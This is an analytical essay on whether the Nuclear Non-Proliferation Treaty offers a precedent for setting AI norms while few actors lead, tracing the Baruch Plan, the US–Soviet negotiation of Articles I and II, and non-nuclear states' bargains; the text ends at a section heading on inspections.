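# The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a precedent for setting AI norms while few actors lead

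## The nuclear treaty and the argument drawn from it

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) is an international agreement to stop nuclear weapons from spreading to more countries. It opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and entered into force on 5 March 1970. The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), the United Kingdom, France and China meet this definition. Every other member is a non-nuclear-weapon state, whatever its technical ability. Non-nuclear-weapon states promise never to acquire nuclear weapons, and they let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which began work in 1957, inspect their civil nuclear industry. In exchange, they get access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament talks.

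A total of 191 states have joined the treaty, including all five nuclear-weapon states, according to the UN disarmament office's page *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) gives the same total, which includes North Korea because the legality of its 2003 withdrawal remains in dispute. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. These three, North Korea and the five nuclear-weapon states make up the nine nuclear-armed states counted in the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026).

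Nine states have nuclear weapons, which is few by the standards of the 1960s. Carl Robichaud, who co-leads the nuclear weapons programme at the funder Longview Philanthropy, recalls in the magazine Asterisk that President Kennedy warned in March 1963 of 15 to 25 states with military nuclear capabilities by the 1970s. Since India's first test in 1974, only Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea have built nuclear weapons for the first time, and South Africa dismantled its six warheads in 1989. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons left on their soil. The low count looks like a success for the treaty, but it does not prove that the treaty was the cause. The treaty is also in trouble. The conference that reviews it every five years closed in May 2026 without a final document, the third in a row to do so, and in November Iranian members of parliament were debating whether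 to leave, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026).

### Bombs, reactors and the fuel cycle they share

Nuclear weapons need fissile material, which is made of heavy atoms whose nuclei split when a neutron hits them. Each split releases energy and more neutrons, which split further nuclei, and the reaction sustains itself if enough of the material is packed closely together. The two most important fissile materials in practice are uranium-235 and plutonium-239, and neither occurs naturally in a form that can be used in a bomb. Natural uranium is only 0.7 per cent uranium-235, and nearly all the rest is the heavier uranium-238. Plutonium has to be made in a reactor.

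Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235 in uranium. Because uranium-235 is chemically identical to the more common uranium-238, a plant must separate them by their small difference in mass. Most newer plants do this by spinning uranium gas through long chains of centrifuges, each of which enriches it slightly. The most common type of power reactor uses uranium enriched to 3 to 5 per cent. Weapon designers want roughly 10 to 25 kilograms enriched to more than 90 per cent, although about 50 per cent is enough for a practical weapon. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, going from the natural 0.7 per cent to 13.5 per cent takes as much separating effort as going from 13.5 to 90. Making ordinary reactor fuel therefore takes a good share of the effort needed to reach weapons grade.

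In any working uranium reactor, some of the uranium-238 captures neutrons and turns into plutonium-239. A reprocessing plant then dissolves the spent fuel in acid and chemically separates the plutonium. About 5 to 8 kilograms is enough for a simple device. Civil and military reactors differ partly in how long the fuel stays in. Fuel removed after two to six months yields fairly pure plutonium-239. Electricity companies prefer to leave fuel in longer, which also builds up heavier kinds of plutonium that make bombs unreliable. Britain's first nuclear power station, Calder Hall, opened in 1956 and produced both electricity and weapon-usable plutonium.

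The nuclear fuel cycle runs from the mine through enrichment and the reactor to the spent fuel. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation points out that every step is part of a peaceful programme and none by itself shows that a government wants a bomb. But a country that masters either enrichment or reprocessing could later make fissile material, which is why the IAEA inspects power programmes. Its inspections and accounting, called safeguards, are meant to check that nobody diverts nuclear material from civil use to weapons.

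### Spread, growth, rules and barriers

"Proliferation" on its own usually means the spread of nuclear weapons to more states, which specialists call horizontal proliferation. Vertical proliferation is the growth of existing arsenals. The NPT has done much better against horizontal than vertical proliferation. According to Robichaud, the United States and the Soviet Union still had 57,000 weapons aimed at each other when the Cold War ended, two decades after the treaty took effect. The world total was an estimated 12,187 warheads in January 2026, and SIPRI expects the long decline to reverse.

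A country may lack the bomb because it cannot build one or because it has decided not to. Technical barriers, such as having no enrichment plant, weaken as knowledge and equipment spread. A norm is a rule that states accept for themselves and expect others to keep, and it matters only for countries that could break it. A treaty adds a legal duty, a definition of what counts as a breach and, in the NPT's case, an inspectorate. Many commentators in the mid-1960s assumed that "those who could, would", as the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies summarizes their view. That assumption is hard to reconcile with Robichaud's count of about two dozen countries that today keep some nuclear capacity as a hedge but have gone no further.

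In practice the line blurs. Safeguards and export controls came in under a norm, and they work partly by raising technical barriers again.

### The terms needed for AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which can write, program and answer questions across many subjects. Each model is an enormous set of numbers called weights. Developers train a model by feeding it text and other data and repeatedly adjusting the weights until its outputs are good. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Training a frontier model takes so many operations that a developer needs a data centre full of specialised chips.

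Running a trained model takes far less computing than training it, and copying its weights is no harder than copying any other large file. Anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model. Some companies keep their weights on their own servers and sell access. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download and modify, and a developer cannot withdraw those weights once they are released.

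People who compare AI with nuclear weapons usually match chips with fissile material, since both are physical, scarce and hard to make. The comparison fits model weights less well, because a developer can share them and keep a copy, which a government cannot do with plutonium.

### The argument from precedent

Heads of AI companies have themselves compared AI to nuclear technology. In May 2023, OpenAI's founders wrote in a memo that "we are likely to eventually need something like an IAEA" for "superintelligence", meaning AI that surpasses human abilities. A separate statement from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and had the support of prominent AI experts.

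The memo called for an agency, and an agency needs a rule to enforce. The IAEA is more than a decade older than the NPT, and in its early years it checked only the materials and plants that governments chose to submit. The treaty broadened its job by requiring every non-nuclear-weapon state that joined to accept safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear activities. So an "IAEA for AI" depends on whether, and when, anyone can agree on a norm for the agency to check. Some people answer that the NPT is a precedent to follow, and that the norm should be set now, while few actors lead. Their argument has seven premises.

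1. The few states that lead in a dangerous technology can agree on a rule about it, even if they are rivals.
2. The other states will accept the rule for a price.
3. Inspectors can check who complies, and suppliers can withhold the necessary inputs from those who do not.
4. The rule changes what states do, so that some of them refrain who would otherwise have gone ahead.
5. The rule outlasts the leaders' advantage and still holds when many more states could break it.
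6. A few actors now lead in AI, and they could agree.
7. AI depends on something that governments can control about as well as they control fissile material.

Therefore the leaders should fix norms for AI now.

Premises 1 to 5 are historical and rest on the nuclear record since the 1940s. Premises 6 and 7 concern AI in late 2026. The case for acting early depends on premise 5. If a rule can outlast the lead that produced it, the leaders have reason to write it early, while they need only each other's consent and can still offer other actors something. Otherwise, an early rule would achieve little beyond some delay.

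The argument also depends on some premises more than others. If premise 2 is false, the leaders could still bind one another, which would be a smaller but real result. If premise 3 or 7 is false, the norm would rest on good faith. Premise 4 is the hardest to establish because nobody can observe a world without the NPT. If it is false, the treaty only wrote down what states were going to do anyway. Even someone who accepts all seven premises must also judge that the rule is worth the burden it places on the people it binds in order to reach the "should" in the conclusion.

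Robichaud comes close to making this argument himself. He draws three lessons for AI. The first is that weak early rules can harden, as the nuclear ones did over three decades and after shocks such as India's test and the discovery of Iraq's secret programme in 1991. The second is that regulators should look for the choke point, which he thinks is computing power in the case of AI, since large clusters of servers can be found and monitored. The third is that norms matter, because most leaders who could have had the bomb chose to do without it. In 2019 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, paraphrased Robert Oppenheimer as saying that "technology happens because it is possible". Robichaud replies that being possible does not make a technology inevitable.

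His own account is more qualified than the seven premises. He gives the treaty only part of the credit and gives the rest to security guarantees, export controls, sanctions and the threat of force. He also dates the taboo on nuclear use from the harm at Hiroshima and Nagasaki. This is a problem for anyone who wants AI norms "now", because on his account the nuclear norm followed a catastrophe that everyone could see. He has doubts about an "IAEA for AI" as well, because inspectors know what a safe civil reactor looks like, but there is no agreement yet on which AI activities are unsafe.

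### How researchers use the comparison

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 English-language articles, preprints and policy reports that draw on nuclear history or nuclear institutions to derive lessons for governing AI. Hatz searched two citation databases, a preprint server and the open web for "artificial intelligence" paired with terms such as "arms control", "nonproliferation" and "atoms for peace", then followed up the reference lists of the works she found. The comparison is popular among researchers, but the number of works is not evidence that most of them find it sound, because Hatz selected works that draw nuclear lessons and left out any that discuss the analogy without engaging with a nuclear case or theory.

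She sorts the 43 by the problem they address. Some ask how societies first deal with a transformative technology, and look back to the 1930s and 1940s, when physicists foresaw the bomb and diplomats failed to put it under international control. Others use deterrence theory to study strategy between rival powers; one proposal adapts mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which each side holds back because its AI infrastructure is open to attack. A third group covers international institutions and agreements, and often treats the IAEA as a model or criticizes it. The last group studies how governments regulate domestic nuclear power stations, including who pays after an accident.

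The NPT is only one of several nuclear precedents in this literature, and it appears mainly under strategy and institutions. Hatz also notices that earlier studies often focus on the first years of the nuclear age, while more recent ones frequently turn to the IAEA, the NPT and later arms-control treaties. She suspects that AI is developing so fast that the best comparison may change before researchers have finished studying the last one.

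Critics of the comparison object that AI is software, that private companies build it and that it has countless ordinary uses. Hatz accepts these differences but argues that the comparison is still useful. In her reading, researchers can take a vocabulary for strategic competition from nuclear history and learn which approaches failed, and ambitious proposals gain respectability because statesmen once took similar ones seriously. None of this requires the two technologies to be closely alike. Researchers can also learn from working out why a policy that worked for uranium would not work for AI.

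This is a fair defence of the literature, but it does little for the argument from precedent. That argument uses the NPT as a template, so it works only if AI resembles the nuclear case in at least two respects, a small group of leaders and a controllable input. It also rests on a single historical example, a weakness that Zaidi and Dafoe, who appear in the review, call the n=1 problem.

One of the warnings Hatz collects bears directly on premise 1. Boudreaux and colleagues compare the NPT with the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, which the Soviet Union rejected as an attempt to cement American dominance. They conclude that the NPT became possible only when both superpowers could destroy each other and both gained from stopping other countries from getting nuclear weapons. They think a comparable agreement on AI is unlikely until the major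 powers share some idea of what stability would mean. If they are right, having few leading actors is not enough to produce such an agreement.

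## How the United States and the Soviet Union came to agree on a rule

The United States and the Soviet Union first negotiated over a rule for nuclear technology in 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, and they failed to agree. Twenty years later, when five states had tested a weapon, they settled the core of the NPT in one autumn of private talks. This suggests that a small number of actors is not enough for rivals to agree on a rule, contrary to a simple reading of premise 1.

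### The plans of 1946

In January 1946 Secretary of State James Byrnes asked a committee to study how the world might control atomic energy. Its leaders were his deputy, Dean Acheson, and David Lilienthal, who had run the Tennessee Valley Authority. Consultants led by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer wrote most of the resulting Acheson-Lilienthal Report. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, consider it the most detailed American plan of the period.

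The consultants thought inspections would not be enough, so they wanted a new UN body, the Atomic Development Authority, to own all the raw material for bombs and carry out every dangerous activity, from mining onwards. Countries could still run power stations on fuel that the Authority had "denatured", or mixed so that nobody could readily make a bomb from it, but denaturing later proved less effective than the consultants had hoped. The Authority would spread its plants among several countries, so that no single government would end up with most of them if the scheme collapsed. The United States would hand over its own plants and material in phases, though the consultants did not say clearly what would happen to its existing bombs.

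Bernard Baruch, the financier whom President Truman chose to present the plan at the United Nations, made it much tougher. He wanted no Security Council vetoes on atomic matters, "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, possibly including atomic attack, and a survey of Soviet resources as the first step. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), the United States would eliminate its stockpile only once the Authority could ensure that no other state could build a bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe describe this order of steps as a "hidden U.S. veto", because the United States would give up little in the early stages and could walk away halfway through, after the Soviet Union had revealed its secrets.

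Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered within days with a plan that reversed the order. All states would ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, each would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would stay. The United States would have been the only country that had to disarm, since no other country had any bombs.

Each government was therefore asking the other to go first, and neither trusted the other enough to do so. Washington was demobilizing its conventional forces and feared the Soviet troops in Europe, so it refused to give up the bomb without adequate controls, according to OSTI's *international control*, a history page from the US Energy Department's information office. The Soviet Union was working at full speed on its own bomb. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* introduces documents from Stalin's files, mostly from the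 last three months of the talks. The Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* interprets these documents as showing that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the negotiations closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable.

On 31 December 1946, ten members of the UN Atomic Energy Commission voted for Baruch's plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which was widely understood as a veto. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

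Zaidi and Dafoe consider the failure "overdetermined", meaning that there were more than enough causes to make the talks fail. By mid-1946 the Truman administration had lost hope and was negotiating for propaganda. So the failure can't be blamed on the American monopoly alone, but the monopoly did create the quarrel over who should go first. Any rule that froze each country's position would have left the Soviet Union without a bomb and the United States with the knowledge of how to make one.

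### The sense of a closing window

For most of the 1950s, neither government treated the spread of nuclear weapons as urgent. In *Nuclear Dominoes, US Nonproliferation Policy, and the NPT*, Miller (2015) found in the archives that President Eisenhower thought America's European allies should have their own nuclear weapons, which would let American troops go home. The Soviet Union promised to help China get the bomb before the two countries fell out.

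Ireland campaigned at the United Nations against the spread of nuclear weapons, and in 1961 the General Assembly unanimously adopted its resolution. It called on the nuclear powers not to give up control of their weapons or pass on the information needed to make them, and on all other states not to make or acquire them. These terms closely resemble the first two articles of the later treaty. The resolution was not binding, however, and it left open what "control" would mean inside a military alliance.

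In February 1963 the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told President Kennedy that eight more countries could join the four existing nuclear powers within ten years. A month later Kennedy publicly warned that there could be as many as 25 nuclear states, about twice McNamara's total. McNamara's list overlooked work under way in Switzerland and Sweden, and the forecasts proved much too high, for reasons that are still in dispute. But policymakers in the 1960s had to make decisions expecting that many more countries would acquire nuclear weapons.

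China tested its first nuclear bomb on 16 October 1964. President Johnson then appointed the Committee on Nuclear Proliferation, led by Roswell Gilpatric, a former deputy defence secretary. Its members disagreed at first but reached a unanimous view. In January 1965 they told Johnson that the world was "fast approaching a point of no return" and that the spread of nuclear weapons could start to accelerate "within a matter of months". They were most worried about India and Japan. Some in Washington were tempted to let them build nuclear weapons as a counterweight to China, but the committee thought that a decision by either to do so would prompt Pakistan, Israel and Egypt to follow, and that Germany could then hardly be expected to hold back.

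The committee recommended a worldwide treaty banning both the transfer and the acquisition of nuclear weapons, and it wanted Washington to put strong pressure on particular countries to join. It also recommended a ban on all nuclear tests, nuclear-free zones in Latin America and Africa, and an early approach to the Soviet Union. It expected Moscow to be receptive because of its "growing vulnerability to proliferation among its neighbors". It advised against delaying the treaty until NATO settled its plans for a joint nuclear force.

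That last piece of advice was awkward for Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, because his department was the main advocate of the joint force. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, warned Johnson that Rusk had "real doubts" about the recommendations, so the White House kept the report from public discussion. American policy did not change immediately.

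### The fleet that stood in the way

The United States had kept nuclear weapons in Europe since 1954, and by 1960 it had thousands there. NATO relied on them because the Soviet Union and its allies had much larger conventional forces. Under nuclear sharing, the weapons stayed in American custody on allied soil, and allied forces were equipped and trained to deliver some of them. Only the US president could release the warheads, and he would do so only in a war. Alberque (2017), in *The NPT and the Origins of NATO's Nuclear Sharing Arrangements*, stresses that American law required this control and that the arrangement was public knowledge. He worked at NATO at the time and was writing to rebut a Russian charge that nuclear sharing breaks the treaty.

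After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, many Europeans began to doubt that Washington would defend them if its own cities were in range of Soviet missiles. In December 1960 the Eisenhower administration proposed a Multilateral Force (MLF) to reassure them. The first version would have given NATO five American submarines carrying Polaris missiles. In 1963 Kennedy replaced the submarines with surface ships, which would have crews of mixed nationality and could not fire their missiles without American consent.

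The Americans intended the fleet partly to stop proliferation. West Germany had a growing economy and the second-largest armed forces in NATO, and some of its politicians talked about nuclear weapons in ways that alarmed both sides of the Cold War. A share in the joint fleet was supposed to satisfy West Germany and tie it to the alliance.

Soviet leaders thought the fleet would do the opposite. In April 1963 the Americans showed the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, a three-article draft treaty that left room for a joint force. Dobrynin replied that West Germany would first replace unanimous decisions with majority votes, ending the American veto. He did not object to NATO's existing arrangements.

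This distinction was the basis of the eventual deal, and Moscow proposed it early. In October 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told his allies that he would not oppose NATO's nuclear sharing as long as a treaty constrained West Germany. Gromyko, by then foreign minister, told Kennedy that the Soviet Union would sign if the Americans dropped the MLF.

Agreement took three more years, and allies on both sides caused much of the delay. Poland's leader, Władysław Gomułka, demanded an explicit ban on multilateral forces, although he had no objection to China getting the bomb. East Germany wanted Moscow to at least keep publicly attacking the MLF. After Khrushchev fell from power in October 1964, the Warsaw Pact governments pressed his successors to take a harder line. Britain came to dislike the MLF and proposed an Atlantic Nuclear Force built around its own bombers and submarines. France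 lobbied against the whole idea and pressed West Germany to stay out.

Johnson did not want to force the MLF on anyone. In December 1964 he leaked his classified instructions to a newspaper so that Moscow and the MLF's enthusiasts in the State Department would understand this. Some of the enthusiasts kept pressing the allies anyway.

### Two drafts and a resolution

The United States submitted a draft treaty to the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee in Geneva on 17 August 1965. Nuclear states would promise not to transfer weapons "into the national control of any non-nuclear state" or do anything else to increase the number of states or organizations with "independent power to use nuclear weapons". The words "national" and "independent" left room for the Multilateral Force (MLF), since a fleet that could fire only with American consent would give no one else independent power. The Soviet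 side complained that the wording would allow a "whole multilateral fleet equipped with hundreds of nuclear-tipped missiles".

The Soviet draft of 24 September closed the gap and went further. It prohibited giving non-nuclear states "the right to participate in the ownership, control or use of nuclear weapons" and handing weapons to their soldiers, even under the command of an alliance. Spurgeon Keeny, of the US National Security Council staff, thought this wording would outlaw arrangements that NATO already had, but guessed that Moscow might drop it if Washington gave up the Multilateral Force (MLF).

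At the time, the two governments could not agree on how to verify each other's compliance. Rusk asked for verification, and Dobrynin answered that their intelligence agencies could do this without any treaty mechanism. Rusk objected that the United States was so open, and its officials so talkative, that only the Soviet Union had anything to hide. The final treaty required inspections only in non-nuclear-weapon states, so no inspector checks whether a nuclear-weapon state has kept its promise not to transfer weapons.

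In November 1965 both superpowers brought rival resolutions to the United Nations, but the delegates instead adopted a text by the eight non-aligned members of the Geneva committee. The vote was 93 to none, with Cuba, France, Guinea, Pakistan and Romania abstaining. The text, Resolution 2028, called for a treaty without "any loop-holes" through which nuclear or non-nuclear powers could spread weapons "directly or indirectly". Its sponsors had other demands, chiefly about what the nuclear powers should do in return. The superpowers could immediately quote the resolution against each other. In January 1966 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, cited the phrase about loopholes in a letter to President Johnson and asked what NATO was really planning.

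In his reply, Johnson defined proliferation as a non-nuclear nation gaining its own nuclear weapons, or the right or ability to fire nuclear weapons without the explicit agreement of an existing nuclear power. He ruled out proliferation to West Germany, but refused to rule out allies taking part in their own defence.

Meanwhile McNamara had found another way to give the West Germans a say. He proposed a committee in which selected allies would discuss targets, plans and the consequences of nuclear war. Officials called this the "software" solution, as opposed to the "hardware" of a shared fleet. In April 1966 Johnson ordered his departments to work on planning and to exclude anything resembling the MLF. Moscow had attacked the committee at first, but in June Dobrynin said Moscow was not concerned about closer consultation.

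### The wording of Articles I and II

Rusk and Gromyko met in New York on 22 September 1966 and agreed that a joint group should write the treaty's text. The next day the Soviet delegation publicly accused the Americans of leaving loopholes for West Germany, which the Americans took as a betrayal. Rusk complained sharply when he met Gromyko on 24 September, and Gromyko made the decisive concession. He said the treaty should state only what it prohibited and should cover warheads but not the aircraft and missiles that carry them. They also agreed that the treaty would not govern control over nuclear weapons in a general war, when "all bets are off".

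Two days later, in Washington, the West German chancellor, Ludwig Erhard, told Johnson that nobody expected a hardware solution any longer, and he settled for a say in nuclear strategy.

The working group had three members from each side: William Foster, Samuel De Palma and George Bunn for the United States, and Alexei Roshchin, Roland Timerbaev and Vladimir Shustov for the Soviet Union. They argued over individual words. The Soviet side dropped its proposed bans on "participation" in nuclear arrangements and on "access" to weapons, which would have prevented training and the stationing of weapons on allied territory. The Americans accepted that the ban on transferring weapons would cover groups of states as well as individual ones.

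They then had to word this in a way that both governments could sign. Selezneva's *Negotiations on Articles I & II of NPT*, which draws on Russian and American memoirs, describes three versions. The first named military alliances and groups of states as forbidden recipients, the second named no recipient, and the third prohibited transfer to "any recipient whatsoever". Johnson and his advisers disliked the first because it was plainly aimed at NATO, which was what Gromyko wanted. Foster eventually said that the United States would not sign a treaty that banned nuclear sharing, and Gromyko gave way and accepted the third version.

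The phrase "any recipient whatsoever" let both sides claim what they needed. It ruled out the MLF, because a NATO fleet would be a recipient, so the treaty did not have to mention NATO or Germany. In Article I of the final text, nuclear-weapon states promise not to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, "directly, or indirectly", and not to help non-nuclear-weapon states make them. In Article II, non-nuclear-weapon states promise not to receive such weapons or control over them, and not to make or otherwise acquire them. On the American reading, bombs kept in West Germany under American guard had not been transferred to anybody, so nuclear sharing could continue even though the treaty never mentions it.

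| Issue | US draft, August 1965 | Soviet draft, September 1965 | Agreed text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads for a joint NATO force | Permitted if the United States kept its veto | Banned | Banned |
| US warheads in allied countries, in US custody | Permitted | Banned, as Keeny read it | No mention |
| Allied training and nuclear planning | Permitted | Doubtful | No mention |

The Soviet Union gave up its hope of using the treaty to loosen NATO's nuclear ties. The United States gave up the MLF, which was a smaller concession than it looks. The British and French opposed the fleet, Johnson had stopped pushing it in 1964, and the Senate debate had shown that Congress would not let American warheads go to it. The *New York Times* had run a mock obituary of the MLF in December 1965. Still, Soviet leaders had reason to want the project's end put in writing, since the State Department had revived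 it before.

Johnson was not sure the deal would hold. Rusk assured him in October that the text would not disturb existing arrangements or NATO planning committees, and that it would allow a future united Europe to inherit French or British nuclear status. Johnson reportedly answered that there was "not one chance in a hundred" that the Soviets would accept it. According to *Non-Proliferation and the Dynamics of the Middle Cold War* (Brands, 2007), the clause about a united Europe was meant to please the West Germans, and neither superpower took the prospect seriously.

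### The interpretations shown to Moscow

Leaving a point out of the treaty was useful only if the other side did not later add its own interpretation. West Germany wanted to know exactly what Moscow had understood, and Rusk worried that a public contradiction from Moscow would give opponents in Germany and Italy a pretext for refusing to sign. The Americans therefore reduced a dozen West German questions to four, wrote out their answers and cleared them with NATO. On 28 April 1967 Foster gave the list to Roshchin in Geneva.

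The first answer was that the treaty "deals only with what is prohibited, not with what is permitted". Allies could therefore have the aircraft and missiles but not the warheads. They could also plan together, and they could host American weapons until "a decision were made to go to war", when the treaty "would no longer be controlling". The last answer repeated that a federated Europe would qualify only if it controlled its own defence and foreign policy.

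In return, the Americans wanted Moscow not to contradict them. Accounts of the Soviet response differ. Alberque, relying on American documents, writes that the Soviet side received the paper without comment and did not raise NATO in the Geneva talks again. Selezneva, relying on Timerbaev, who was in the working group, writes that Moscow firmly refused to be bound by one-sided interpretations and that the Americans took sole responsibility for theirs. Both accounts could be true, since a government can reject an interpretation in private and still choose not to attack it in public. In either case, the Americans had evidence that the Soviets tolerated their interpretation, but not that they agreed with it.

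The American and Soviet delegations presented identical drafts in Geneva on 24 August 1967. They left Article III, on inspections, blank because the Western allies still disagreed about who would inspect them. The two countries filled in the article by January 1968 and sent the treaty in March to the General Assembly, which endorsed it in June.

The silence lasted more than forty years. The Soviet Union still thought that nuclear sharing violated the spirit of the treaty, but it muted its criticism because it had nuclear weapons of its own in allied countries. After it withdrew them, the United States was the only one of the two with nuclear weapons abroad. Since 2014 Russia has said that NATO's arrangements break Articles I and II. The drafters had reached agreement by leaving the text ambiguous, and the question reopened more because of a change in who benefited from the ambiguity than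 because of any new discovery about the text.

### Why the superpowers wanted a treaty

None of this explains why two enemies wanted the treaty badly enough to overrule their allies. Miller, a political scientist, argues in his draft paper that the Americans changed course because China's test made them fear a chain reaction. He reasons that a nuclear enemy is dangerous to Washington, whereas a nuclear ally may help deter a common enemy, and stopping that ally may use up a lot of money and goodwill. A government that thinks each case of proliferation can be contained will therefore decide case by case whether to oppose it. A rule for everybody makes sense only if one new nuclear state makes the next more likely.

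China's test was likely to encourage other countries to seek the bomb. Its rivals would feel less safe, and others would envy its prestige. China was also poor, which suggested that many other countries could build a bomb too. And China was the first state in its region to have the bomb.

The Gilpatric report fits this argument closely. The committee considered letting India or Japan arm against China and rejected the idea because it did not believe the spread "would or could be stopped there". But the timing doesn't fit Miller's account as well. McNamara and Kennedy were already predicting in early 1963, before China's test, that many states would get nuclear weapons, and the American draft of August 1965, ten months after the test, still allowed for the MLF. Fear of a chain reaction probably explains why the Americans wanted a universal rule, but quarrels inside NATO and opposition in Congress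 explain at least part of why they were able to give up the MLF.

*Superpower Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty*, a 2013 paper by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman that Miller summarizes, emphasizes control of allies. In their view, each superpower at first saw some value in arming its clients against the other side. France and China then showed that a client with its own bomb no longer needs its patron and stops following instructions, so the superpowers colluded to keep their other clients dependent.

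French behaviour supports this theory, since de Gaulle was withdrawing France from NATO's military command during the treaty talks. So do the Soviet break with China and Khrushchev's refusal to share Gomułka's relaxed view of more communist states getting the bomb. West Germany fits less well. The theory leads one to expect each superpower to worry mainly about its own side, yet Moscow spent years demanding that Washington control an American ally. Barely twenty years after the war, fear of a German bomb was enough of a motive for that. Brands adds that cooperation between the superpowers further strained their alliances, so if the aim was to keep allies obedient, the treaty also partly undermined that aim.

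Dane Swango argues in a 2009 dissertation, which Miller also discusses, that Moscow wanted the treaty to stop West Germany from getting nuclear weapons and Washington wanted it to stop India. In his view, a rule for everybody was an "egalitarian façade" that spared them from naming either country. Brands provides some evidence for this, reporting that American officials proposed the September 1966 concessions that summer, after developments in India had prompted Johnson to look for a compromise. Miller does not deny that India mattered, but objects that American policy had earlier been fairly relaxed about an Indian bomb. He thinks fear of what such a bomb would lead to changed the policy.

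These explanations conflict less than the papers' titles imply. Someone in Washington who feared a chain reaction of proliferation would start with India, as the Gilpatric Committee did, while someone in Moscow could want the same treaty because of Germany alone. Foster and Roshchin had to agree only on the rule's wording, not on the reasons for it, and they made some effort to avoid agreeing on more.

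### Few leaders, equal leaders or frightened leaders

Comparing the two negotiations can help show which conditions mattered, although two cases cannot settle the question. Fear was present in both. In 1946 the American public and its leaders widely believed that atomic weapons would destroy cities in any future major war, and Zaidi and Dafoe credit that belief with getting radical plans considered at all. Those plans still failed, so shared fear was not sufficient for agreement. In the 1960s the fear was not entirely shared.

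Small numbers were not enough either. They helped because six diplomats could rewrite a sentence in a night and then bring their allies along. But only two of the five states with the bomb wrote the rule. France did not take its seat in the Geneva committee, China had none, and neither joined the treaty until 1992. Having few possible suppliers was more useful. The United States and the Soviet Union could go ahead because they had most of the weapons that anyone might transfer and most of the allies who might want them.

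The remaining explanation is parity, which Boudreaux and colleagues think made the difference. The Soviet arsenal was still smaller than the American one in 1966, so equality in numbers cannot have been necessary. But by then the Soviet Union had a bomb and the means to use it. A ban on newcomers no longer left it at a permanent disadvantage, and neither side had to disarm first and trust the other to follow. This was probably the most important change on the Soviet side since 1946.

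The effect of parity is hard to isolate because the rule had also become less demanding. Baruch and Gromyko were arguing over who would own the world's uranium and who would destroy their bombs. The negotiators of 1966 asked their own governments to continue withholding bombs from other countries, as both mostly had since the 1940s. The United States also gave up a proposed NATO nuclear fleet that had never been built. Two much less equal powers might have accepted a rule that required so little of them, and Baruch's plan might well have failed even under parity.

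Premise 1 therefore holds only in a narrower form than people who cite the NPT tend to need. Two rivals agreed to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons, which both already had. The Gilpatric Committee had urged Johnson to seek, alongside the treaty, a halt in the production of fissile material for weapons, a freeze on missiles and bombers, and cuts of perhaps 30 per cent. The superpowers signed the treaty without agreeing to any of these measures.

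## What the states without nuclear weapons gave up and received

Non-nuclear-weapon states gave up the right to make or acquire a bomb under Article II of the NPT and agreed to inspections under Article III. Premise 2 is that other states will accept a rule like this if they get something in return. Articles IV to VII and a Security Council resolution, passed a week after the General Assembly approved the treaty, set out what the non-nuclear-weapon states received. Most of it consists of promises, and the two superpowers had the final say on their wording.

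### The committee in Geneva

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed between themselves in 1961 to set up the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee. Five members belonged to NATO (the United States, Britain, Canada, France and Italy) and five to the Warsaw Pact (the Soviet Union, Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Romania). The other eight were Brazil, Burma, Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Nigeria, Sweden and the United Arab Republic (now Egypt). The American and Soviet delegates co-chaired the committee. Attempts to create working groups had failed, so most drafting took place in the co-chairmen's private meetings, according to the U.S. Department of State's *The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency During the Johnson Administration*, a secret history that the government released in 2018. The history relies on American cables, so it documents Washington's fears better than what Mexico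 or India wanted.

The eight non-aligned members wanted the nuclear powers to give something up too. In September 1965 they argued that a ban on proliferation should be "coupled with or followed by" tangible steps towards nuclear disarmament. Two months later they got the principle into Resolution 2028, which called for "an acceptable balance of mutual responsibilities and obligations" between the nuclear and non-nuclear powers.

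The steps they had in mind were a halt to the production of fissile material for weapons, a freeze on missiles and bombers, and a ban on all nuclear tests. President Johnson had proposed all three in January 1964, so his delegates found them awkward to oppose, but the United States did not want to tie them to the treaty. The Soviet Union had no interest in the first two.

India went furthest, circulating a draft treaty among the eight in July 1966 that would have stopped the production of fissile material for weapons, legally required the nuclear powers to reduce their arsenals, and put every country's nuclear facilities under inspection. Washington instructed its embassies to say that a third draft would be "particularly unfortunate" while it sought a compromise with Moscow. The Mexican and Brazilian delegates had already said that the eight would not agree on a draft, and the effort petered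 out.

India did get a change in terminology. Its officials disliked being called "non-nuclear" because India had a large civil nuclear programme, so early in 1966 the Americans started writing "non-nuclear-weapon state" instead.

### Inspections, and whose inspectors

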